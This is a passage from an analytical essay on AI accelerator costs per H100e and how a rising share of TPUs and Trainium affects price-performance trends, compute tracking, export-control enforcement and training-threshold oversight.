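Other companies' chips therefore added between one and four percentage points a year. The choice of unit made a bigger difference. The 49% also doesn't seem to depend on TPUs. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 GPU of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 GPU of 2016, which is the same improvement of 49% a year.

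### Dollars per H100e

To see what the mix does, it's easier to turn price-performance upside down and use dollars per H100e. The average price of a fleet is then:

average dollars per H100e = sum over all chips of (share of compute × dollars per H100e)

This gives the same answer as dividing total spending by total H100e. The prices below are the estimates discussed earlier, using the midpoint of any range. The H100 price is for 2025.

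| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Dollars per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $26,000 | 1.00 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $42,000 | 2.53 | $16,600 |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | 1.32 | $7,600–11,400 |
| TPU v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | $13,000 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,150 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |
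| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | $8,500 | 0.26 | $33,000 |

A GB200 costs about $15,000 per H100e, a TPU v7 about $5,000 and a Trainium2 about $6,000. The TPU figure could easily be wrong by a third. It would be $3,400 at the lowest outside estimate of the v7's price, $8,000 a chip, and $6,300 at the top of Epoch AI's range.

The low prices are specific to certain chips and sellers rather than common to non-GPU designs. AMD's MI300X is a GPU and costs much less per H100e than Nvidia's GPUs, while the Siyuan 590, which isn't a GPU, costs more than an H100. The TPU v5p, which Google was still buying in 2025, was only slightly cheaper than a GB200.

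Newer chips sometimes cost more per H100e than older ones. The GB300 costs more per H100e than the GB200, and the TPU v7 costs more than the v6e. In both cases, part of the extra cost is for memory, which H100e doesn't count.

### The composition effect

Suppose that GPUs cost $15,000 per H100e and non-GPU chips cost $5,000. If non-GPU chips provide 20% of the compute, the average is:

0.8 × $15,000 + 0.2 × $5,000 = $13,000

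If their share doubles to 40%, the average becomes:

0.6 × $15,000 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $11,000

The average price falls by 15%, so a dollar buys 18% more computing power, even though no chip's price or speed has changed. If computing power per dollar grew at its normal rate of 49% a year, the average price would fall by a third in a year, from $13,000 to about $8,700. An 18% gain takes five months on that trend and nearly eight on the older 30% trend.

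The share is also unlikely to rise by 20 points in a year. Non-GPU chips went from 22% of shipments in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and were still at about 30% in mid-2026. At the same two prices, the rise from 22% to 30% would have cut the average from $12,800 to $12,000, about as much as two months of the trend would.

The direction of the effect depends on which non-GPU chips are gaining share. In the third quarter of 2025, Huawei's Ascend chips accounted for 7% of the world's spending on AI chips but provided 4% of the computing power, so they cost more per H100e than Nvidia's. If the extra 20 points in the example came from Chinese chips at $20,000 per H100e instead of TPUs, the average would rise to $14,000.

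A change in the mix of GPUs can matter just as much. Nvidia's H20 for China cost roughly $80,000 per H100e and accounted for about a tenth of all spending on AI chips in the third quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's figures give an average of $25,100 per H100e for that quarter, or $23,200 without the H20. The collapse in H20 sales in 2025 lowered the average independently of any improvement in hardware.

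### Share of compute and share of spending

Cheap chips make up a smaller share of spending than of compute. With the same two prices:

| Non-GPU share of compute | Average per H100e | Non-GPU share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $13,000 | 8% |
| 25% | $12,500 | 10% |
| 40% | $11,000 | 18% |
| 50% | $10,000 | 25% |
| 75% | $7,500 | 50% |

When non-GPU chips supply 25% of compute, they account for $1,250 of the $12,500 average, or 10% of spending. Buyers would spend as much on them as on GPUs if they supplied 75% of compute.

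In the third quarter of 2025, TPUs and Trainium2 together made up 27% of the computing power sold but 10% of the money spent on it.

The gap between the two shares is an easy source of error. An analyst who knows only that non-GPU chips have 10% of spending might weight the prices by that share and get an average of $14,000 per H100e:

0.9 × $15,000 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $14,000

The correct figure is $12,500. An average of dollars per H100e should be weighted by compute shares, and an average of H100e per dollar by spending shares. Weighting dollars per H100e by spending shares makes compute look more expensive than it is, and the error grows with the price gap between the chips.

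### Whether the prices are comparable

The $15,000 is Nvidia's sale price, which has to cover its engineers, software and profit, while the $5,000 is what Google pays Broadcom for a finished module. Epoch AI acknowledges that using these procurement costs makes TPUs and Trainium look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

Google doesn't publish what it spends on designing TPUs and writing software for them. If it spent $2 billion in 2025, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would add about $700 to each of the 2.8 million H100e of TPUs shipped that year. The TPU v7 would then cost nearly $5,900 per H100e instead of $5,150. Design costs alone wouldn't close the gap, and they fall per chip as volumes grow.

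Profit margins matter much more than production costs. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $2,800 per H100e to produce and a TPU v7 costs $2,200. The TPU is about 23% cheaper to produce but about 65% cheaper to buy. Most of the composition effect is therefore profit that Google no longer pays to Nvidia, and only a small part comes from lower production costs.

A chip also needs a server, a network, a building, cooling and electricity, and those costs differ less between the two designs than the chip prices do. The gap is already smaller for complete racks. Anthropic's purchase of 400,000 TPUs for about $10 billion works out at $10,700 per H100e. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200s costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $17,600–19,200 per H100e. That makes the TPU rack about 40% cheaper, or 25% cheaper at HSBC's lower estimate of $2.6 million for the Nvidia rack.

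Total cost of ownership (TCO) adds running costs to the upfront cost and spreads the total over the hours a chip is in service. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that a TPU v7 costs Google 44% less per chip-hour than a GB200 would. The GB200 is slightly faster, so the saving per H100e is 39%. For a customer who rents TPUs from Google, SemiAnalysis put the saving at up to 30% per chip-hour, or 24% per H100e.

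The next table repeats the 20%-to-40% example with each of these costs, assuming every GPU is a Blackwell and every non-GPU chip is a TPU v7.

| Cost measure | Non-GPU cost per H100e (GPU = 100) | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price | 33 | 15% |
| TCO to Google | 61 | 8% |
| TCO to a customer renting from Google | 76 | 5% |
| Production cost | 77 | 5% |

The 5–8% range is more useful for working out how much computing a budget can buy. The 15% applies only to the money spent on chips.

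More recent estimates are similar. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts the cost of a TPU v7 at $1.03 per chip-hour for Google and higher for outside buyers. It doesn't give the higher figure, but SemiAnalysis published its test results using both costs, and the ratio between the two sets implies about $1.21. The same results imply about $1.73 for a B200.

| Who pays | Dollars per chip-hour | Dollars per H100e-hour |
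|---|---|---|
| Google, for its own TPU v7 | $1.03 | $0.44 |
| A lab that buys TPU v7s | about $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Anthropic, renting TPU v7s (November 2025 estimate) | $1.60 | $0.69 |
| A large buyer of B200s | about $1.73 | $0.76 |

The rental price includes Google's margin. Google can set the price anywhere between its costs and what customers would otherwise pay for GPUs, so a chip that is cheap for Google isn't necessarily cheap for the lab that rents it. The first row is the relevant one for studying Google's costs, and the second and third are relevant for studying Anthropic's budget.

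All of these figures divide by peak speed, which SemiAnalysis argues is unfair to TPUs. Even in tests of only large matrix multiplications, Blackwell GPUs reached 70-something percent of their advertised peak, because they can't draw enough power to hold their top clock speed. In real training, GPUs typically reach about 30%. SemiAnalysis calculates that useful arithmetic would cost Google the same on TPUs at 15% of their peak as on a GB300 at 30%. Anthropic, which rents its TPUs, would break even at 19%. If TPUs reached 40%, useful arithmetic would cost Google 62% less and Anthropic 52% less. But the 40% is what SemiAnalysis expects from two companies with expert TPU programmers, not a measurement. A customer without that expertise could easily lose most of the advantage.

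Measured inference costs also vary with the task. In SemiAnalysis' tests at 100 tokens per second per user, Google's Ironwood TPU cost 19% less per token than Nvidia's B200. But when each system could use its best available serving software, Nvidia's GB300 had an advantage of about 30% over the TPU at mid-range response times, even with the TPU counted at Google's internal cost. Nvidia also kept its lead on 4-bit models.

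### A lower level or faster growth

A composition effect on growth lasts only while the mix of chips is changing. Suppose the non-GPU share rose from 20% to 40% over two years while every chip family improved at 49% a year. The fleet's price-performance would grow by 62% a year during the shift and return to 49% afterwards. It would remain 18% higher than it would have been without the shift. An analyst who mistook the 62% for a lasting trend and extended it for another five years would overestimate performance per dollar by about 50%.

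The gain from a growing non-GPU share is also limited. If non-GPU chips took the entire market, the average would fall from $13,000 to $5,000 per H100e. This one-time, 2.6-fold improvement would equal about two and a half years of the normal trend.

The data since 2023 look much more like a change in level. This table uses Epoch AI's quarterly figures, converted to 8-bit operations:

| Quarter | All chips, per H100e | Nvidia's main lines, per H100e | Difference |
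|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | $30,000 | $32,300 | 7% |
| Q3 2024 | $25,100 | $31,600 | 20% |
| Q3 2025 | $13,600 | $16,700 | 18% |
| Q4 2025 | $13,600 | $16,100 | 16% |

Other companies' chips pulled the overall average further below Nvidia's during 2024, as Trainium2 arrived and Google improved its TPUs. The difference then stopped growing. Nvidia's average nearly halved between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, which lowered the overall average far more than any shift towards custom chips did.

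The growth rate would change lastingly only if custom chips improved faster than GPUs generation after generation. Two or three generations of data aren't enough to establish that they do. The price-performance of Google's training chips improved by about 59% a year, from $13,000 per H100e for the TPU v5p in late 2023 to $5,150 for the v7 in late 2025. Nvidia's improved by about 43% a year from the H100, at its 2023 price of $30,000, to the GB200 two years after the H100's launch. But the v6e, from Google's cheaper line, had already reached $4,400 per H100e, so a comparison starting from it would show TPUs getting slightly worse.

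The effect can also reverse once Epoch AI averages in what outside customers pay for TPUs. Suppose half of the non-GPU compute in the 40% example went to outside customers at $10,000 per H100e, and the other half stayed at $5,000. The average would be $12,000 instead of $11,000, so half of the apparent gain would disappear because Google had found new customers.

### Whether competition has moved Nvidia's prices

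A growing non-GPU share could lower the average price of compute more by pushing Nvidia to cut prices than by changing the mix of chips. If competition cut GPU prices by 30%, from $15,000 to $10,500 per H100e, the average price at a 20% non-GPU share would fall by 28%, from $13,000 to $9,400. That is nearly twice the drop from doubling the non-GPU share.

Nvidia's accounts show no sign of such a cut. Its gross margin was 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024 and 73.4% a year later (NVIDIA, 2025). In the quarter to October 2026 it was 74.8% (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026), even though TPU shipments had grown rapidly. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled over the year to October 2026, to $107.6 billion. The margin covers the whole company, so it could hide a discount on one product or for one customer, but it could hardly hide a general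 price cut of 30%.

H100 prices fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. This is weak evidence of competition from TPUs, because Nvidia was replacing the H100 with a GPU that cost little more than half as much per H100e, which would have lowered H100 prices even without TPUs.

SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia responds to this pressure by investing in the frontier labs rather than cutting prices, since a price cut would reduce its margin and alarm its shareholders. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet this way, before running any TPUs. Such investments wouldn't reduce Nvidia's reported margin or the chip prices in Epoch AI's series, so the savings wouldn't show up in price-performance trends.

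The estimated 30% price cut is probably too high if it counts Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount. Nvidia receives shares in return, so OpenAI's existing owners give up part of the company. The investment lowers OpenAI's compute costs only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares, or that OpenAI couldn't have raised the money elsewhere on similar terms. The threat of buying TPUs may well have improved OpenAI's bargaining position, but that is different from a 30% price cut, and smaller buyers can't make the same threat.

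Shortages also protect Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI notes that leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, and TPUs need the same scarce memory and packaging as GPUs. As long as Google can't make enough TPUs for every customer who wants to switch, Nvidia can sell its whole output without lowering its prices to match Google's costs.

GPU prices could rise next. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. If GPU prices per H100e rose by 10%, the average price at a 40% non-GPU share would be $11,900, cancelling nearly half of the gain from the larger share. A 22% rise would cancel all of it. Nvidia's new Rubin generation may still lower the price per H100e even if each GPU costs more, as Blackwell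 did. Rubin's first $20 billion of sales came after Epoch AI's series ends, so the 49% trend doesn't yet include them.

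## What a growing share does to compute tracking

Compute tracking means estimating how much AI computing power exists, where it is and who uses it. Forecasters need the totals to project how large future training runs can get. Economists also use them. For example, staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) have studied Epoch AI's data on AI clusters alongside import statistics. Export officials want to know how much computing power reaches countries under US restrictions, and governments worried about the most capable models want to know which organisations could train one.

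A growing non-GPU share makes compute tracking less accurate, especially for individual companies. Methods that rely on sales and prices lose the most accuracy. Methods that rely on physical evidence lose less, but they work much better if the analyst knows which chip is in the building.

### When one company sold most of the chips

In 2023, Nvidia supplied about 85% of the AI computing power that analysts could count. Its quarterly accounts are public, so anyone with a reasonable idea of its prices could estimate most of the world total. Epoch AI still has the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in those for Trainium.

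Nvidia's accounts also contain clues about who uses its chips. Its latest annual report mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that generated a meaningful amount of revenue for Nvidia by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

A rough calculation shows how much accuracy the shift to other chips costs. Suppose analysts know GPU computing power to within 15% and non-GPU computing power to within 35%, which are roughly the ranges for Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of Nvidia's H100s and Google's v6e TPUs. If the two errors are independent:

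error in the total = √[(GPU share × 15%)² + (non-GPU share × 35%)²]

The error in the world total is 14% when non-GPU chips make up 15% of compute, 15% when they make up 30%, and 19% when they make up 50%. The total becomes only slightly less certain because independent errors partly cancel. For a company with Google's mix of chips, about three-quarters non-GPU, the error is 26%.

### Revenue and capital spending

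A supplier's accounts can replace a custom chip's missing sales figures, as Broadcom's do for TPUs. Trainium has no comparable supplier accounts, and Epoch AI had to cut its estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a total.

It used to be easier to work out who owned custom chips than who owned GPUs. Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. To divide up Nvidia's GPUs, it had to combine analysts' estimates with Nvidia's own statements, such as one that its five largest customers provided slightly over half of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Google's new TPU customers complicate the rule for TPUs, which Epoch AI planned to revisit once outside sales began.

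Analysts can check those estimates against capital spending, but only for companies that buy mostly GPUs. Epoch AI first assumed that Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, as in 2024. That implied Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending had fallen during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%.

The same check doesn't work for Google, which spent about $90 billion in 2025. TPUs accounted for $12–13 billion of that, and the servers and buildings around them probably cost several times as much, so the rest could cover a wide range of GPU purchases. Amazon's total is even harder to interpret because it includes warehouses.

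### Customs records

Customs data is one of the few sources that custom chips don't, in principle, make less useful, because customs officers record goods that cross a border whether or not anyone has sold them. A TPU shipped from Taiwan to one of Google's American data centres is therefore recorded as an import.

In October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI introduced the AI Chip Imports explorer, which uses these records to estimate where chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*). Chips that China makes for itself never cross a border, so the explorer adds them from data on domestic production.

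The American share of new computing power in the first half of 2026 was 78%. China has 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

These national shares would still be roughly right even if the records missed custom chips entirely. TPUs and Trainium made up about 24% of the world's stock by August 2026. If the explorer had missed all of them, and 90% were in the United States, the true American share would be 76% instead of 72%, and China's would be just under 8%.

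Converting trade values into computing power is harder. Customs codes cover much more than AI accelerators. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports under the main code for processors at $304 billion in 2023, while sales of AI accelerators that year were only about $40 billion. Even if an analyst could isolate the accelerators, the same declared value would represent different amounts of computing power for different chips. At the prices given earlier, $10 billion buys about 0.7 million H100e of GB200s or 1.9 million H100e of TPU v7s. An analyst who treated all imports as Nvidia GPUs would miss nearly two-thirds of the computing power in a shipment of TPUs.

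Customs data can also point to smuggling when two countries report the same trade differently. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch fits known smuggling cases but doesn't prove smuggling.

Smuggling mostly involves merchant chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which would be about a million H100s or 700,000 GB200s. When Google and Amazon only rented out their chips, smugglers had no distributor to buy them from.

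### Power and satellite images

Analysts can estimate a data centre's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, or take it from the owner's statements. To convert power into computing, they need to know which chips the site holds. Suppose the computing equipment at a site draws 1 gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of Trainium2 is worth 754 H100e, and a megawatt of a mix of Nvidia GPUs and TPUs 977:

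- Trainium2: 1,000 MW × 754 = 754,000 H100e
- Nvidia and TPU mix: 1,000 MW × 977 = 977,000 H100e

An analyst who assumed the site held the mix when it held Trainium2 would overestimate its computing power by 30%. Assuming Trainium2 when the site held the mix would give an underestimate of 23%. Using the average of the two estimates, about 866,000 H100e, would limit the error to a 15% overestimate if the site held Trainium2 and an 11% underestimate if it held the mix.

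Other possibilities widen the range:

| Chips at the site | H100e per megawatt | H100e at 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | about 480 | 0.48 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 690 | 0.69 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 754 | 0.75 million |
| Mix of Nvidia GPUs and TPUs | 977 | 0.98 million |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,210 | 1.21 million |
| Google TPU v7 | about 1,390 | 1.39 million |

The 977 figure is the midpoint between 945, for the mix of Nvidia GPUs that OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025, and 1,009, for all of Google's TPUs since the v5 generation. The last row combines the v7's rated power of 960 watts with Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the server. A site with only new TPUs would have 43% more computing power than an estimate based on the mixed figure.

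A chip's generation matters at least as much as whether it is a GPU. A gigawatt of GB200s provides 75% more computing power than a gigawatt of H100s, though both are Nvidia GPUs. Knowing when a site's chips arrived may therefore be even more useful than knowing that the site belongs to Google or Amazon.

Estimates are uncertain even when the chip is known. With Epoch AI's allowance for error in Trainium2's efficiency, the gigawatt site would have 640,000–905,000 H100e, and the equivalent range for the mix is 780,000 to 1.2 million. The estimate also depends on what the gigawatt covers. If it includes cooling and other overheads, the computing equipment may draw only 590–910 megawatts, which would put a Trainium2 site at 440,000–690,000 H100e. This ambiguity can cause a larger error than confusing Trainium2 with the mix.

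Outsiders often learn a site's chip type from the press, as they did for Amazon's Trainium campus in Indiana. Epoch AI relies on at least one industry analyst's claim that the Mississippi site also holds Trainium chips.

Satellite evidence covers only a minority of the world's chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 large sites in July 2026, with about 12 million H100e, or 27% of deployed AI computing power. Those figures imply a world total of 44 million H100e, well above the 35–37 million delivered by August, so the 12 million probably includes capacity in buildings still under construction.

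A building's location is also weak evidence of who uses the chips inside. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives this caveat for its own national shares, since customers in other countries can rent many of the systems through the cloud. The Federal Reserve treats the totals for China as lower bounds because they include only systems that Epoch AI could verify.

### Cloud spending

A lab's rental bill gives another estimate of the computing power it uses:

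H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on compute at the end of 2024 and paying about $1.95 per H100e-hour. That gives 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000–298,000. The assumed price ranges from $1.50 to $2.50, partly because Anthropic's TPUs and Trainium chips probably cost less than GPUs at market rates.

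The method has mixed results even for OpenAI, which rented almost only Nvidia chips. At the end of 2025, its estimate was within 6% of the one based on electric power. A year earlier, its estimate was 506,000 H100e, about 32% above the power-based estimate of 384,000.

Custom chips make the price of compute much harder to guess, because it varies by contract. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that Anthropic rented TPU v7s for $0.69 per H100e-hour. SpaceX's price for renting GPUs to Google in 2026 works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour. A billion dollars a year would rent 165,000 H100e at the first price and 25,000 at the second. The year between the two prices probably explains part of the gap, but an analyst who sees only a lab's total bill can't tell which price applies.

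### Developers' own reports

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing which chips they use. Most don't. Hugging Face notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of closed models. The share of developers who report it themselves must be lower, because Epoch AI also uses other evidence.

A named chip is also less informative when a developer uses several kinds. Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on both Trainium and Nvidia hardware, but no one can calculate the size of the run from that without knowing the number of each.

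### Export rules

US export rules define the chips they control by performance rather than by brand or type. The main category, 3A090, uses total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Its central threshold has been 4,800 since 2023. TPU v7 and Trainium2 both score far above that, so the rules cover them as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

Until recently, US export controls covered shipping chips but not renting them out. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs the controls, said they did not cover cloud computing. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that no one could legally ship to China without a licence. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude these rented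 chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had long required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, and confirmed this in guidance in May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). On 19 November 2026 it extended the requirement to data centres that supply "significant" computing power to such companies. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The next table converts that threshold into chips and the power of the computing equipment.

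| Chip | Score per chip | Chips at the threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 1.1 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 0.6 MW |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 0.4 MW |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,900 | 325 | 0.5 MW |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,400 | 1,150 | 1.0 MW |

Four or five Nvidia racks reach the threshold and make up only about a thousandth of a gigawatt site, so satellite images can't show whether an operator is complying. Enforcement has to rely on the operators' customer records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to check who their customers are and who owns those customers.

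The rule's wording suits custom chips surprisingly well. If Google moves its own TPUs to its own building abroad, the shipment is controlled even though nothing is sold. If Google later rents a Chinese company enough of those TPUs to exceed the threshold, the change of use itself requires a licence. The rule also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's work among several buildings. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, so the operator may also need to know what its customer uses the chips for.

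The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter files a report. Amazon and Google would presumably use this exemption for their own chips, which would give the government shipment records that aren't public. But the reports cover only five countries, and they don't help outside analysts unless the government publishes totals.

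Another part of the rule applies at the factories that make both custom and merchant chips. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show it when the designer comes from certain countries. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon, so a check at the foundry doesn't depend on who sells the chip, or on whether it is sold at all. The check can't cover the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei.

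Congress may go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill concerns remote access to controlled items generally, which would include TPUs and Trainium, although Introl says it is meant to close the loophole for renting GPUs.

### Location checks

Proposals to track individual chips fit merchant chips better. One common design measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses whether such methods are practical and worth their cost for enforcing export controls.

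The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips before they leave the United States or move between other countries. It defines those chips by their export classification, so it covers TPUs and Trainium. It would also require companies with export licences or other authorisations to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted.

A location check would give Nvidia information it lacks, because it sells through server makers and distributors to buyers it may never deal with. Google already knows where the TPUs in its own buildings are. If Google ran the check there, it would only be confirming its own records, so the government would learn something new only if someone else ran it. Requiring a check would still make sense for TPUs in customers' buildings, where Google is in much the same position as Nvidia.

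### Training thresholds

Some laws count training operations rather than chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. An operation on a TPU counts the same toward these thresholds as one on a GPU.

Outsiders can rarely count the operations in a training run. A developer has to report that it has crossed the threshold, and anyone checking needs to know the number and type of chips, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed it reached. If a run used 30% of peak 8-bit speed, the gigawatt site would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 2.6 days with Trainium2 and 2.0 days with the Nvidia and TPU mix. Confusing the chips would not change whether the owner of a site that size could cross the threshold.

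Much smaller sites could also cross the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer with 90 days would need only about 22,000 H100e, which would draw 29 megawatts as Trainium2 or 22 megawatts as the mix. That is less than the first building at Huawei's Horinger site. Tracking data centres can identify who could train a model with several times the threshold compute, but a list of everyone who could reach the threshold would have to include many organisations that no public database covers.

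### Hidden volumes and few owners

For regulators, the concentrated ownership of custom chips may more than make up for the lack of sales data. At the end of 2025, Google and Amazon owned about 86% of the world's non-GPU computing power, and Chinese companies owned most of the rest. GPU ownership was more spread out, with about a third of GPU computing power outside the five largest US hyperscalers. A US official who wanted to locate most of the TPUs and Trainium chips could ask two listed companies, both with long experience of export rules. To locate the same share of GPUs, the official would have to ask many more owners, including small cloud companies abroad.

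This is much less help to public forecasters, who can't require companies to answer. Amazon's Trainium2 total came from a single earnings announcement, and Google has never published a total for TPUs. A few voluntary disclosures could make custom chips easier to count than GPUs, but the companies choose when to disclose and how to define the number. Amazon's term "landed", for example, leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

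The concentration is also starting to weaken, as Google sells TPUs to outside customers and Amazon prepares to do the same with Trainium. Each sale will make the chips' ownership and location harder to track and give smugglers a possible source of supply. But it will also create a market price and add a customer with its own financial accounts, which may help analysts estimate how many of these chips exist.
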